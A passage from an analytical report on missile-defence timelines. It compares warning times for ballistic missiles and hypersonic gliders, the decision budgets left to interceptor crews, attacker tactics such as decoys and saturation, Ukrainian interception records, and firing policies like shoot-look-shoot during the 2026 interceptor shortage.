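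| Intercontinental missile, minimum-energy, 9,000–10,000 km | 30–35 min (Wright and Fetter) | 20 min (Wright and Fetter) |
| Intercontinental missile, depressed, 7,500 km | 21 min (Wright and Fetter) | 5 min (calculated) |
| Intercontinental glider, 7,500 km | 25 min (calculated) | 4 min (calculated) |
| Fractional orbit at 120 km, 7,500 km | 18.5 min (Wright and Fetter) | 2–5 min |

The 20 minutes of warning for an ordinary intercontinental missile is longer than a single radar at the target would provide, because the United States has warning radars far forward along the expected paths. For the fractional orbit, the two-minute figure is the time the warhead takes to cover 1,000 km, the distance at which Wright and Fetter expect a radar to detect it. The five-minute figure comes from their timeline of an attack on the United States.

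### Do gliders shorten the warning?

RAND's *Hypersonic Missile Nonproliferation* makes the best-known case that hypersonic missiles leave less time to respond. It warned that gliders and hypersonic cruise missiles would "further compress the timelines for a response" by the country under attack. It also said that if such missiles spread beyond the United States, Russia and China, other countries might put their forces on a hair trigger. In RAND's 2017 press release, *U.S.-Russia-China Cooperation Could Hinder the Proliferation of Hypersonic Missiles*, one of the researchers said nations would have an incentive to become "trigger-happy".

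The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Slowing the Hypersonic Arms Race* (2021) argued, largely on the basis of Tracy and Wright's model, that gliders offer few meaningful advantages over existing missiles in speed or stealth.

Much of the disagreement arises because the sides start timing at different points in the flight. RAND starts when a surface radar detects the missile, which leaves 12 minutes for a ballistic missile and 6 for a glider at a range of 3,000 km. But at intercontinental range, a ballistic warhead on a depressed trajectory also stays low, and it gives a radar at the target only about a minute more warning than a glider does. Countries therefore had reason to worry about their radar warning long before gliders existed.

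A country with infrared satellites gets warning within about a minute of launch, because a glider needs the same kind of large, bright rocket as a ballistic missile. On the figures above, a glider attack over 7,500 km then leaves about 24 minutes, compared with 29 for a ballistic missile on a minimum-energy trajectory and 20 for one on a depressed trajectory. At a range of 3,000 km, the glider leaves slightly more time than the ballistic missile. Tracy and Wright are right that gliders do not revolutionize warning time.

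Few countries have such satellites. Tracy and Wright name the United States and Russia, which have had them since the 1970s, and China, which was reportedly building a system when they wrote. A country that has only surface radars and no ally to pass on a warning gets no warning until its radars detect the missile. RAND was writing about such countries, so its conclusion holds for them even though the missiles are no faster.

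Late radar detection can reduce the time left to respond even when satellites have detected the launch, because the United States has long required radars to confirm satellite warnings before it treats an attack as certain. In Wright and Fetter's timeline, radars confirm an ordinary intercontinental attack 10 minutes after launch, leaving 20 minutes before the warheads arrive. With a fractional orbit, confirmation comes 15 minutes after launch, leaving 5 minutes. Their timeline concerns the president's decision on nuclear retaliation and does not model gliders. But a glider flies even lower than their 120 km orbit, so its confirmation would also come late under the same rule. Tracy and Wright's claim that gliders are unlikely to meaningfully shorten the time to respond therefore holds better for the first alert than for radar confirmation.

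Defenders also can't determine a missile's target from an early alert alone. After a ballistic missile's rocket burns out, its path is predictable, and defenders can soon calculate the target from radar data. A glider, however, can turn. Wright and Fetter calculate that one starting at 6.5 km/s could travel more than 6,000 km forward and up to about 1,400 km to either side, so even after a satellite detects the launch, the possible targets may span half a continent. DIACC's article *Hypersonic Aircraft* lists this unknown impact point as a reason decision time could shrink, separate from speed and radar horizon.

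The uncertainty about where the glider can go narrows as it slows, because turning reduces its range. At 4 km/s, a turn of only 25 degrees requires a sideways speed of 1.7 km/s, which the glider has to get from aerodynamic lift. Tracy and Wright calculate that by the time their glider is too dim for the newer satellites to detect, it can reach at most 400 km ahead and 200 km to the side. That is still an area about the size of Pennsylvania, and the commander of a battery inside it cannot decide whether to fire until a radar has the glider in view.

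The assessments of 2025 and 2026 have largely left the dispute unresolved. *Report to Congress Hypersonic Missile Defense*, a Congressional Research Service report reposted by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, says that most surface radars detect hypersonic weapons late in flight, leaving "minimal time" to launch interceptors, but its account of the problem gives no figure for that time. The American Physical Society's panel left glide vehicles out of its 2025 study because defending against ordinary North Korean missiles was already extremely hard. Wright and Fetter concluded in November 2026 that low orbital attacks could halve the time leaders have, but that the United States could still respond unless the attacker disguised the launch as a satellite launch.

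### The decision budget of a single battery

A battery defending a base has to hit the glider during its dive, and it usually needs its own radar track to do so. Suppose it intercepts the glider 30 km away with an interceptor that averages 1.8 km/s, and its machine delay is 10 seconds, as in the sea-skimming example. The interceptor needs 17 seconds to cover that distance. The glider would cover the last 30 km in about 30 seconds if it began its dive at Mach 5, or 15 seconds if it began at Mach 9. The time left for a human decision is the time in view minus the machine delay, the interceptor's flight time and the glider's time over the last 30 km. The inputs are illustrative and the results are rough.

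| Distance at which the radar detects the glider | Budget if the dive begins at Mach 5 | Budget if the dive begins at Mach 9 |
|---|---|---|
| At the horizon, about 800 km | 345 s | 240 s |
| 400 km | 185 s | 115 s |
| 150 km | 55 s | 25 s |

With a powerful radar, the crew has minutes, far more than a ship has against a supersonic sea-skimmer. If the radar detects the glider only at 150 km, the crew has less than a minute, and against the faster glider it has close to the 18 seconds of the Mach 2.5 sea-skimming example. Across these cases, the radar's range changes the available time more than the glider's speed does. Tracking satellites or a distant radar can help by cueing the battery's radar to find the glider sooner, and by letting the crew start thinking before the battery's radar detects it.

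The faster glider is also at the limit of what a Patriot interceptor can catch. Wright and Tracy estimate that if a glider starts its dive above about Mach 10, the interceptor would probably miss even if the crew decided in time.

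## Missile features that shorten the defender's time

Designers can shorten the defender's decision time in several ways besides making a missile faster. The table sorts the common ones by the part of the engagement they affect.

| Feature | Effect on the engagement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low flight and small radar signature | Delays detection | Kh-101 (Russia) |
| Late sprint | Shortens the final run | 3M-54 Kalibr (Russia) |
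| Terminal manoeuvre | Spoils the predicted intercept point | New SSM (Japan) |
| Decoys and mixed trajectories | Lengthen identification | Iskander-M (Russia) |
| Coordinated arrival | Makes targets queue for the same crew and launchers | Zircon, fired alongside ballistic missiles (Russia) |

### How each feature takes time

The Kh-101 is a subsonic cruise missile that Russian bombers fire at targets on land. Radars have little time to engage it because it flies very low and has a small radar cross-section, according to *Guerre en Ukraine (2025-2026)*, an analysis on the French military website Theatrum Belli. But its flight over defended country is long and slow, which gives many crews and fighter pilots a chance to shoot it down. Late detection is therefore a much bigger problem for a lone ship or battery than for a whole country. On 26 February 2026, the Ukrainian Air Force reported downing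 all 24 Kh-101s that Russia had launched, according to Ukrinform's *Air Defense Forces destroy two Zircon missiles, 24 cruise missiles*.

The 3M-54, an anti-ship member of Russia's Kalibr family, cruises below the speed of sound and then releases a final stage that sprints at nearly Mach 3, according to its manufacturer's export figures. Suppose the missile in the sea-skimming example crosses the horizon at 300 m/s and speeds up to 850 m/s when it is 20 km away (an illustrative distance). The crew then has a budget of about 34 seconds. That is almost twice as long as they would have if the missile flew at 850 m/s all the way, but less than half the 73 seconds they would expect from the first speed measurement. The Kalibrs that Russia fires at Ukrainian cities are a land-attack version without the sprint, so their interception record doesn't show how well defenders can stop a missile that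 has it.

A manoeuvring missile can invalidate the fire-control solution, the computer's prediction of where missile and interceptor will meet. A swerve at 3 g for two seconds puts the missile about 60 m from where it would have been. A guided interceptor, unlike a gun shell, can correct for some of that. Japan's New SSM, a subsonic anti-ship missile, performs barrel rolls in the middle and final parts of its flight. iHLS's *Not Just Fast* reports this at second hand from a video shown at a defence technology symposium. The article also mentions a shape that reduces the missile's radar visibility and two kinds of seeker, which make it harder to jam. The video does not show that a ship's defences would miss the missile.

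Manoeuvres can also shorten the time in which launching an interceptor makes sense. Theatrum Belli puts the engagement window of the Patriot system's PAC-3 MSE interceptor at 20 to 30 seconds, and says the target must fly steadily for at least 10 of them. It gives no source for these figures. If they are roughly right, a missile that starts turning early can close the window while the crew is still deciding.

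The Iskander-M is a quasi-ballistic missile, meaning that it follows a flattened arc and steers along the way. *Iskander*, by two researchers at the British defence think tank RUSI, says that the missile can carry six decoys and fly more than one kind of path. Most reports give it a peak altitude of 50 km, but the Russian news agency TASS described a 2017 exercise in which one climbed to 100 km while flying to a target only 140 km away.

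RUSI considers whether Russia now uses such steep paths to shorten the defenders' reaction time. Without air resistance, a missile that peaks at 100 km would fly for almost five minutes, while one launched over the same distance at 45 degrees would fly for less than three. However, the steep missile would fall through the last 20 km in about 15 seconds instead of 29. A steep path therefore gives a defender with early warning more time, but gives one who can engage only at low altitude about half as much. It also reduces the missile's range.

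Better decoys could also explain the Iskander's success and would fit reports of a software upgrade, but RUSI found no concrete evidence for this explanation. The PAC-3's own radar is good at telling decoys from warheads. Decoys use up the defender's time when it has to watch each object for longer to identify the warhead.

Attackers can also time their missiles to arrive together. *Why do Russian strikes on Kyiv become harder to intercept?* (Polishchuk, 2026) describes one night in July 2026 when Russia reportedly launched 25 ballistic missiles and 10 Zircons, along with other missiles and 125 drones, mostly at Kyiv. If 35 fast missiles arrived within three minutes and one officer had to approve every shot separately, the officer would have about five seconds for each. The computers that rank targets would also have more targets to process. After a similar attack, a source told the Kyiv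 Independent (*Ukraine's air defense missile deliveries drop by two-thirds*) that stopping every missile would have been virtually impossible even with more interceptors.

RUSI doubts that saturation explains the Iskander's record. Many Iskanders hit targets that no other missile was attacking, and on some readings of the data Ukraine does better against larger groups. That may be because Russia aims its large attacks at cities such as Kyiv, where Ukraine keeps its Patriots.

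### The 1998 National Academies model

The National Academies committee found in 1998 that a moderate cut in radar cross-section makes up for flying at Mach 6.5 instead of Mach 8. It based this on a model of a hypothetical defence assembled from open literature. The defence's radar could detect a target of one square metre at 160 nautical miles (296 km), and its range against smaller targets shrank with the fourth root of their radar cross-section. The defence took 8 seconds to react, and its interceptor averaged Mach 5.

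The committee calculated the distance at which the interceptor could first meet the missile. For a missile with a radar cross-section of one square metre, that distance was at least 55 nautical miles at every speed tested. For a cross-section of 0.01 square metres, it fell to 22 nautical miles at Mach 4, 12 at Mach 6.5 and 6 at Mach 8.

Solving the model's equations for the cross-section shows that the "moderate" reduction has to be 40 to 55 percent. With that reduction, the defence meets the Mach 6.5 missile no farther out than it meets the Mach 8 missile.

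The committee did not calculate the time left for a human decision, but its inputs are enough to do so. The next table gives the results, assuming that the 8-second reaction time is machine delay and that the intercept can happen as late as directly above the battery.

| Radar cross-section | Budget at Mach 4 | Budget at Mach 6.5 | Budget at Mach 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m² | 220 s | 120 s | 90 s |
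| 0.1 m² | 110 s | 55 s | 35 s |
| 0.01 m² | 50 s | 15 s | 5 s |

A Mach 4 missile with the smallest signature leaves a crew less time than a Mach 8 missile with the largest. Speed alone is therefore a poor measure of threat, and headlines that rank missiles by speed leave out signature, which the committee considered the most important variable. Speed still matters, especially for a missile that is already hard to detect. Going from Mach 6.5 to Mach 8 removes two thirds of the crew's time when the signature is smallest (bottom row) and a quarter when it is largest (top row).

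The model assumes that the missiles all have the same size and shape, fly level and, in the main results, do not manoeuvre. Radar is the only sensor, so the faster missile's extra heat does not help the defender. The committee also expected interceptors to be much better by the time anyone could field such a missile, around 2015. The finding is most reliable as a comparison between missiles, and the seconds in the table would differ for a real battery.

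### What very fast missiles give up

The committee assumed that faster missiles fly higher, at about 26 km for Mach 4, 33 km for Mach 6.5 and 35 km for Mach 8. The reason is drag, which grows with $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho v^2$, where $\rho$ is air density and $v$ is the missile's speed. This quantity is almost the same in all three cases, about 25 kilopascals. Air at sea level is about 145 times as dense as at 35 km, so a missile that descended from 35 km to sea level without slowing would meet about 145 times the drag.

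Flying low reduces a missile's range, even at moderate speeds. Export figures for Russia's supersonic P-800 Oniks list a range of about 300 km if it cruises high and descends near the end, but only about 120 km if it stays low throughout.

Heat is the other obstacle. Air that a missile brings to rest at its nose warms from its original temperature $T$ to about

$$T_0 = T\left(1 + 0.2\,M^2\right),$$

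with temperatures in kelvin and $M$ the Mach number. At sea level that means about 60°C at Mach 0.9, 375°C at Mach 2.5 and 1,450°C at Mach 5. The last figure is somewhat too high because very hot air absorbs energy in other ways. High up, the air at the nose is about as hot, but there is so little of it that it heats the missile much more slowly.

A missile that flies higher crosses the radar horizon farther away, which gives defenders back some of the time they lose to its speed. A Mach 8 missile at 35 km takes more than five minutes to reach a ship after crossing its radar horizon, compared with 92 seconds for the subsonic sea-skimmer in the earlier example, although only a powerful radar could detect it that far away. The Mach 5 sea-skimmer with its 3-second budget is best treated as a limiting case, because no missile has been publicly proven to cruise just above the waves at that speed.

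High speed also makes it harder for a missile's seeker to work. The hot nose interferes with infrared sensors, and at very high speeds the air around the missile can become electrically charged and block radio waves. A faster missile needs more room to correct its aim. The radius of a 10 g turn is about 1 km at Mach 0.9 and 30 km at Mach 5, so a fast missile has to find a moving ship from much farther away or slow down first.

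### Zircon's claimed speed

Russia describes the Zircon as a hypersonic cruise missile that reaches Mach 9. But Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, describes it as a solid-fuel, quasi-ballistic missile with a recorded maximum speed of Mach 6.8 (Rushton, 2026, *Ukraine's military intelligence reveals capabilities of Russian Zircon missiles*). HUR puts the warhead at 120 kg, less than that of a cheap Russian cruise missile.

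Theatrum Belli defends the higher speed, citing a Zircon that covered 580 km in three minutes in March 2024, an average of about Mach 9.4. At HUR's maximum speed the trip would take more than four minutes, so the dispute depends on a timing difference of little more than a minute. Public alerts would be an unreliable way to time the flight. Fenbert (2026), in *'A missile reaches Kyiv in 2-4 minutes'*, reports that during one strike in July 2026 the sirens sounded two minutes after the explosions.

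The final speed matters more to an interceptor crew. Defence Industry Europe's *Russia uses Zircon hypersonic anti-ship missiles against Ukrainian cities* says the missile slows to between Mach 2 and 2.5 at the end of its flight, which would make it easier to hit. Theatrum Belli objects that a missile under power could not lose so much speed in a few seconds. That objection is much weaker if HUR is right about the solid-fuel motor, because such motors usually burn out early and the missile then coasts. Neither side has published tracking data.

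### Interception records from Ukraine

Almost all the published figures come originally from the Ukrainian Air Force or the Defence Ministry, which have an interest in looking effective to the countries that supply their weapons. RUSI used a dataset that the Ukrainian researcher Petro Ivaniuk compiled from strike reports. Kyiv Post added up the Air Force's figures for January 2026. The figures for three attacks in February come from Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Air Force* (2026), Ukrinform and ArmyInform's *Zircon, Iskander-M, Shaheds* (2026).

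Interception figures for the Kinzhal, a ballistic missile that Russia launches from aircraft, are harder to trace. ArmyInform's *Kinzhal, Iskander and thousands of drones* (2025) gives the number downed in November 2025, but the number launched comes only from Báo Nghệ An, a regional Vietnamese newspaper citing Ukrainian statistics. The summer and autumn totals for 2026 come from Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepted 29 out of 195 Russian ballistic missiles in July* (2026) and The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026).

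| Period | Missiles | Launched | Reported downed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2022 – Oct 2025 | Iskander-M, Kinzhal | 939 | 227 (24%) | RUSI |
| June – Sept 2025 | Iskander-M, North Korean KN-23 | 179 | 67 (37%) | RUSI |
| Nov 2025 | Kinzhal | 27 | 11 (41%) | ArmyInform, Báo Nghệ An |
| Jan 2026 | Ground-launched ballistic | 54 | 21 (39%) | Kyiv Post |
| Jan 2026 | Zircon | 3 | 0 | Kyiv Post |
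| Feb 2026, three attacks | Zircon (some possibly Oniks) | 10 | 8 | Militarnyi, ArmyInform, Ukrinform |
| July 2026 | Ballistic, including Zircon | 195 | 29 (15%) | Kyiv Independent |
| 5 Aug 2026 | Zircon | 4 | 0 | Kyiv Independent |
| Sept – Nov 2026 | Ballistic and hypersonic | 331 (estimate) | 26 (8%) | The New Voice of Ukraine |

The interception rate in the last row is probably too low because its 26 interceptions appear to leave out Zircons. They include eight in September and 11 in October, which match the numbers of Iskander-type missiles in the ministry's monthly lists. *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026) lists eight Zircons separately, and *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists one more. Including these nine raises the rate to about 11 percent. The number launched is an outside estimate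 because the Air Force stopped giving missile numbers in its overnight reports in August, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine stops publishing Russian missile-attack data as interceptor shortage bites* (2026).

Even the July figures vary by source. Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor* lists 123 ballistic missiles in July strikes on civilian targets, with 28 percent intercepted. That makes about 34 interceptions, close to the ministry's 29, so the two sources differ mainly in the number of launches. The monitor also reports that Ukraine has jammed Kinzhals, making them miss widely, and that Russia has paused production of them. Neither autumn list mentions a Kinzhal, so there is no usable interception rate for it in 2026.

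The Pentagon confirmed in May 2023 that Ukraine had shot down a Kinzhal with a Patriot. Theatrum Belli goes too far in arguing that the true interception rate for both Kinzhal and Zircon is close to zero. Its evidence is that nobody has published wreckage that clearly belongs to a Kinzhal, but it also notes that Ukrainian law strictly limits what people may publish about strikes.

These rates are a poor measure of how many seconds a crew had. The ministry blamed July's result on a critical shortage of interceptors, and only Patriot reliably stops ballistic missiles in Ukraine. The interception rate for ballistic missiles fell from 37 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 17 percent in April, according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation. It was 40 percent in June, according to Euromaidan Press' *Year ago, Russia fired 28 ballistic missiles in month at Ukraine* (2026), although the missiles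 had not become slower. The averages also combine very uneven results. In 273 of the 345 attacks in RUSI's data, Ukraine intercepted none of the Iskanders or Kinzhals, often perhaps because no Patriot was in range.

Slower missiles are not always intercepted more often. The Kh-22, an old Soviet anti-ship missile that climbs to 40 km and dives at about Mach 4, is slower than the Zircon by any estimate. Theatrum Belli counts only two interceptions in 362 launches between 2022 and August 2024. The Air Force reported downing three missiles of the Kh-22 family on the night of 3 February 2026 alone.

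## How many shots the time allows

The decision budgets so far allow for one launch. If that interceptor misses, the missile gets through unless another interceptor is already in the air or the crew still has time to launch one. A crew can save time by firing a salvo, or save interceptors by waiting to see whether the first one hits before launching another, a method called shoot-look-shoot.

### Firing patterns and the interceptors they use

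A crew can also mix the two patterns. In shoot-shoot-look, it fires two interceptors, checks whether the target survived, and fires a third if it did. It can also fire one before the check and two after.

Let $p$ be the probability that a single interceptor destroys the missile, and suppose that each shot succeeds or fails independently. After $n$ shots, the missile survives with probability $(1-p)^n$, whatever the order. The order affects only how many interceptors the crew fires on average. If the planned rounds contain $s_1, s_2, s_3, \dots$ interceptors, the average is

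$$E = s_1 + s_2(1-p)^{s_1} + s_3(1-p)^{s_1+s_2} + \dots,$$

since each round takes place only if the missile has survived all the earlier ones. The formula comes from Atkinson and Kress, in *Hard and Soft Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats*, who use 0.7 as a pessimistic value for $p$ and 0.9 as an optimistic one. With 0.7, the patterns compare as follows.

| Pattern | Chance of destroying the missile | Average interceptors fired |
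|---|---|---|
| One shot | 70% | 1 |
| Salvo of two | 91% | 2 |
| One, look, one | 91% | 1.3 |
| Salvo of three | 97.3% | 3 |
| Two, look, one | 97.3% | 2.09 |
| One, look, two | 97.3% | 1.6 |
| One, look, one, look, one | 97.3% | 1.39 |

One look cuts the average number of interceptors used from 3 to 1.6, and a second look saves only another 0.2. Atkinson and Kress therefore suggest that defenders should pay for one good look, and that further looks may not be worth the money. They also prove that firing the smaller salvos first is cheapest.

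That proof assumes there will be time for every round. If the crew has only an even chance of getting to the second round, firing one interceptor and then two lets 16 percent of missiles through, while firing two and then one lets through 6 percent. A crew that doubts it will get a second round therefore has good reason to start with two, even though this uses more interceptors.

Checking the results of the first shots before firing again helps even more against a group of missiles. With eight interceptors and four missiles, firing two at each missile gives a 69 percent chance of stopping all four. If the crew fires one at each, checks which missiles are left, and divides the other four interceptors among them, the chance is 90 percent.

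A crew or computer short of time can simply spread its interceptors as evenly as possible over the incoming missiles. Hong (2026), in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats*, proves that this is the best plan for a single salvo against identical missiles. Six interceptors spread evenly over four missiles let 0.78 missiles through on average, compared with 1.26 if each interceptor picks its target at random. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, extend the result to repeated rounds with a deadline, such as the last feasible intercept. An even spread remains optimal if all the missiles are equally hard to hit, and in their simulations it often does well when they are not.

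All these percentages assume that misses are independent, which they often aren't. If the radar has lost the missile, or the software has mistaken the warhead for a decoy, every interceptor fails. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, accounts for this by multiplying the result by the probability that no such shared failure occurs. If that probability is 0.95, two shots at $p = 0.7$ succeed 86 percent of the time instead of 91, and no number of shots can raise the success rate above 95 percent. The value of $p$ may also be too high. Wilkening estimates $p$ for the older Patriot interceptor in the 1991 Gulf War at 0.09 to 0.25, or possibly lower. Even at 0.25, a salvo of four would stop only 68 percent of missiles.

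### What a second shot costs in seconds

The time needed for shoot-look-shoot is easiest to find by working backwards. The second interceptor has to meet the missile no closer than the minimum safe distance $d$. It flies for $d/u$ seconds to get there, so when it leaves, the missile is $d(u+v)/u$ away. Before that launch, the crew needs $c$ seconds to check what the first interceptor did, and the missile covers another $vc$ in that time. The first intercept must therefore happen at a distance of at least

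$$D = \frac{d(u+v)}{u} + vc.$$

The first interceptor has to fly out to $D$ instead of $d$. Putting $D$ into the budget equation gives the decision budget for an engagement that keeps a second shot in reserve:

$$B_2 = \frac{R-D}{v} - \frac{D}{u} - M.$$

The table applies this to the sea-skimming example, with detection at 27.6 km, an interceptor at 900 m/s, a safe distance of 2 km, a machine delay of 10 seconds and an illustrative check of 3 seconds.

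| Missile speed | Nearest point for the first intercept | Budget with one shot | Budget with a second shot in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 3.6 km | 73 s | 66 s |
| 850 m/s | 6.4 km | 18 s | 8 s |
| 1,700 m/s | 10.9 km | 3 s | None |

Leaving time for a second shot uses up the first interceptor's flight time plus the time needed to check the result. This takes 7 seconds against the slow missile, 10 against the middle one and 15 against the fastest, because the first intercept must happen farther out when the missile is faster. At 1,700 m/s, the first interceptor would have to launch two seconds before the missile crossed the horizon, so a second sequential shot is impossible even with no machine delay. With the 10-second delay, time for a second shot runs out at about 1,080 m/s, a little over Mach 3, which is roughly half the speed at which there is no time for even one shot.

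Firing three shots in sequence leaves 57 seconds against the slow missile but is impossible against one flying at 850 m/s. Firing a salvo takes little more time than firing a single shot. If the launcher needs one second between interceptors, a salvo of two leaves 17 seconds at 850 m/s and 2 seconds at 1,700 m/s.

*Shoot-Shoot-Look for an Air Defense System* describes a way to look without then waiting for a second launch. A second group of interceptors takes up position while the defender checks the results of the first, and an algorithm then assigns the second group to the attackers. The study found that this either raises the defended target's chance of survival or reduces the number of interceptors needed. In the sea-skimming example, having the second interceptor already on its way would leave about 12 seconds at 850 m/s instead of 8. But the method saves ammunition only if the spare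 interceptor can be sent after another missile.

### What the check gives the crew

The 3-second check includes no time for a person to decide on the second shot. If a person has to order it, the time they take is added to $c$, and each second added to $c$ leaves $1 + v/u$ fewer seconds for the first decision. At 850 m/s, that is almost two seconds. If an officer needs four seconds to decide whether to fire again, none of the eight seconds available for deciding whether to fire at all are left. A crew can hardly make two separate decisions against a missile of that speed, so it must either fire the second shot according to a rule or give it up.

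Delay can also use up interceptors. At 850 m/s, an order within 8 seconds leaves time for a second shot if the first misses. An order between 8 and 18 seconds does not, but for most of that period the crew can still fire two interceptors at once and have the same 91 percent chance of a hit. This uses 2 interceptors instead of an average of 1.3. If the crew fires only one to save ammunition, the chance of a hit falls to 70 percent.

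The look also gives the crew a chance to notice that the first order was wrong. Suppose the track belongs to an airliner. A salvo of two has a 91 percent chance of destroying it, and the crew can't act on anything it learns after launch unless the system can abort an interceptor in flight. With shoot-look-shoot, the first interceptor misses 30 percent of the time, and the crew can then decline to fire again. This is a weak safeguard, because the first interceptor destroys the airliner the other 70 percent of the time, and three seconds is very little time to reconsider. The look helps more when a rule has misclassified a whole group of objects, because the crew can stop after the first one.

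The firing pattern is often chosen before the attack. According to *VLS Missile Mix, Firing Policy, and Deterrence Against Red Salvos*, a Naval Postgraduate School summary, the ship's captain traditionally sets the firing policy, usually one policy for all types of threat. Policies such as shoot-look-shoot stay the same regardless of how far away the radar found the missile or how many interceptors are left. On the figures above, shoot-look-shoot is a sensible policy against subsonic missiles, but there isn't time to carry it out against the fastest ones.

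### Second shots against ballistic missiles

Defenders have much more time against long-range ballistic missiles. The American Physical Society notes that the 20 to 30 minutes an intercontinental warhead spends in midcourse may be enough for more than one attempt. In 2020, the US Missile Defense Agency proposed having several systems try in turn. Ground-based Midcourse Defense interceptors in Alaska and California would try first, then the Navy's ship-based Aegis system, and finally perhaps a version of THAAD, an Army system that intercepts missiles near the end of their flight.

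A second layer gives defenders a second shot even if each layer has time to fire only once. Wilkening calculates that two layers that each stop 97 percent of warheads would together stop about 99.9 percent, provided that they share no common failure. He adds that the last layer seldom has time for a second try of its own. In his theatre example, Patriot's PAC-3 interceptors form the lower layer and have time only for a salvo. The upper layer helps only against missiles that fly above its minimum intercept altitude, which he assumes is 40 km for THAAD and about 70 km for the Navy's system. Short-range missiles may stay below that.

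Theatrum Belli gives a Patriot crew's engagement window as 20 to 30 seconds, without citing a source. If that is right and the first interceptor flies for 17 seconds, as in the glider example, the crew has between 3 and 13 seconds to check the result and order a second shot.

The Defense Science Board's *Science and Technology Issues of Early Intercept Ballistic Missile Defense Feasibility* (2011), a study by advisers to the Pentagon, uses the word "battlespace" for the time between the first and the last possible shot. A defender can lengthen it by shooting earlier or by being able to shoot later. The board assumed that checking the result of an intercept takes 20 seconds. In its model of Europe, with three ships and one land site, the slower type of interceptor could cover most of the continent, but it left time for a second shot only in small pockets behind the batteries.

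Shoot-look-shoot shrinks the area one site can defend, because the second interceptor has less time to fly and cannot reach as far. Wilkening estimated that covering the continental United States this way would take four to nine sites, each with its own stock of interceptors. For a small national defence, the extra stocks roughly cancel the number of interceptors that shoot-look-shoot saves.

According to the American Physical Society, the existing American homeland defence would fire a salvo of four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead, and nobody has ever tested it in shoot-look-shoot mode. Its 44 interceptors would then be enough for 8 to 11 objects, including decoys. The blog post *Ballistic Missile Defense* (Mostly Missile Defense, 2012) traced the official claim of effectiveness in the "high 90s" to firing four interceptors at each target. Four independent shots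 have a 97 percent chance of at least one hit even if each has only a 58 percent chance of hitting.

### Confirming that the missile is dead

Shoot-look-shoot depends on the crew correctly judging whether its first shot destroyed the missile. A crew that misjudges may waste an interceptor on a missile it has already destroyed or let a live one through.

The Defense Science Board considered a raid of 30 missiles, with a kill probability of $p = 0.85$ per interceptor. It said that a 90 percent chance of stopping them all requires a salvo of four interceptors per missile, but by its own assumptions three are enough. If the crew can tell perfectly which missiles survived the first shot, the average falls from 3 interceptors per missile to 1.3. If the crew mistakes 3 percent of surviving missiles for dead ones, the chance of stopping all 30 drops from 90 percent to 79. Adding interceptors to the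 second round cannot raise it above 87 percent, because the crew does not fire at missiles it believes are dead. To get back to 90 percent, the defence has to fire two interceptors at each missile in the first round, which raises the average from 1.3 to about 2 and gives up over 40 percent of the saving. The board also assumed that crews would mistake dead missiles for live ones ten times as often as the reverse, which wastes still more interceptors. It concluded that mistaking even a few percent of live missiles for dead ones makes the whole effort not worth doing, and that nobody had yet shown they could assess kills that accurately.

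Confirming a kill in space is hard because the sensors are far away and the evidence is a brief flash and a cloud of fragments. *Development of Kill Assessment Technology for Space-Based Applications* (Erlandson, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes instruments that recorded the images, spectra and polarisation of intercepts. The team mounted them on a 1.6-metre telescope on Maui and collected data during missile flight tests. Their work became the basis for sensors in orbit.

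The Space-based Kill Assessment system is meant to show commanders whether they need a second shot, according to Inside Defense. It consists of 22 sensor packages on commercial satellites, each with three single-pixel light detectors that record the flash of an intercept but cannot track objects. The American Physical Society thinks the system might distinguish a hit on a heavy warhead from a hit on a light balloon, but doubts it could tell a warhead from a piece of the rocket. In 2017, American commanders did not consider it a proven solution, according to government auditors cited by the society.

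Atkinson and Kress assume that the defender always knows whether an interceptor has destroyed its target, and they consider this reasonable. It may be reasonable for a missile that breaks up in view of a ship's radar, but it would be a mistake to expect the same savings against warheads in space.

### Firing policy in the shortage of 2026

Firing interceptors in salvoes saves time but uses up stock, and in 2026 the stock ran short. By April, American forces had fired more than 1,200 Patriot interceptors in the war with Iran, and each cost over $4 million (Crissy, *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause*, 2026). Kyiv Post puts PAC-3 production at 500 to 600 a year, so replacing 1,200 would take at least two years. By late July, a think tank estimated that the US Patriot stockpile had fallen by some 65 percent (ABC News, *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%,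 think tank estimates*, 2026). General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, had warned before the war that the shortage would last into 2030 (CBS News, *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war*).

These American warnings concern stocks. The clearest statements that firing policy has changed come from Ukraine. American doctrine calls for two PAC-3s per target. A Ukrainian Patriot commander quoted by Militarnyi in April said that it calls for two to four against some complex targets, but that his crews destroy such targets with one. Yehor Cherniev, deputy head of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, confirmed that the country had to conserve interceptors, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian military adopts new tactics for Patriot systems, report says* (2026).

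The commander's remark shows that single shots can work, but not how often. At $p = 0.7$, a crew that fires one interceptor with no time for another lets through 30 percent of the missiles it engages, compared with 9 percent for a salvo of two. Even so, Atkinson and Kress prove that when there are more missiles than interceptors, a defender destroys the most missiles by never firing more than one interceptor at a time. A stock of 100 interceptors then destroys 70 missiles on average, compared with about 45 if they are fired in pairs without waiting to see whether the first hits. Their proof treats all missiles alike, though, and a commander may still want to fire two at a missile heading for a power station.

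No firing pattern helps once the launchers are empty. Michigan Public's *The soaring demand for Patriot missiles, from the Middle East to Ukraine* (2026) reports that after an attack with 27 ballistic missiles at the start of August, President Zelenskyy said Ukraine had intercepted only one because it had no Patriot interceptors.

The shortage has also given crews more to decide. Ukrainian operators switched their Patriots to manual mode so that the system would not waste interceptors on cheap drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine rewrote the Patriot playbook* (2026), which draws on New York Times interviews with air-defence commanders. A person then has to judge whether each target is worth an interceptor, which uses some of the seconds the crew would need to see whether the first shot hit and fire again.

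## Delays from detection to weapon assignment

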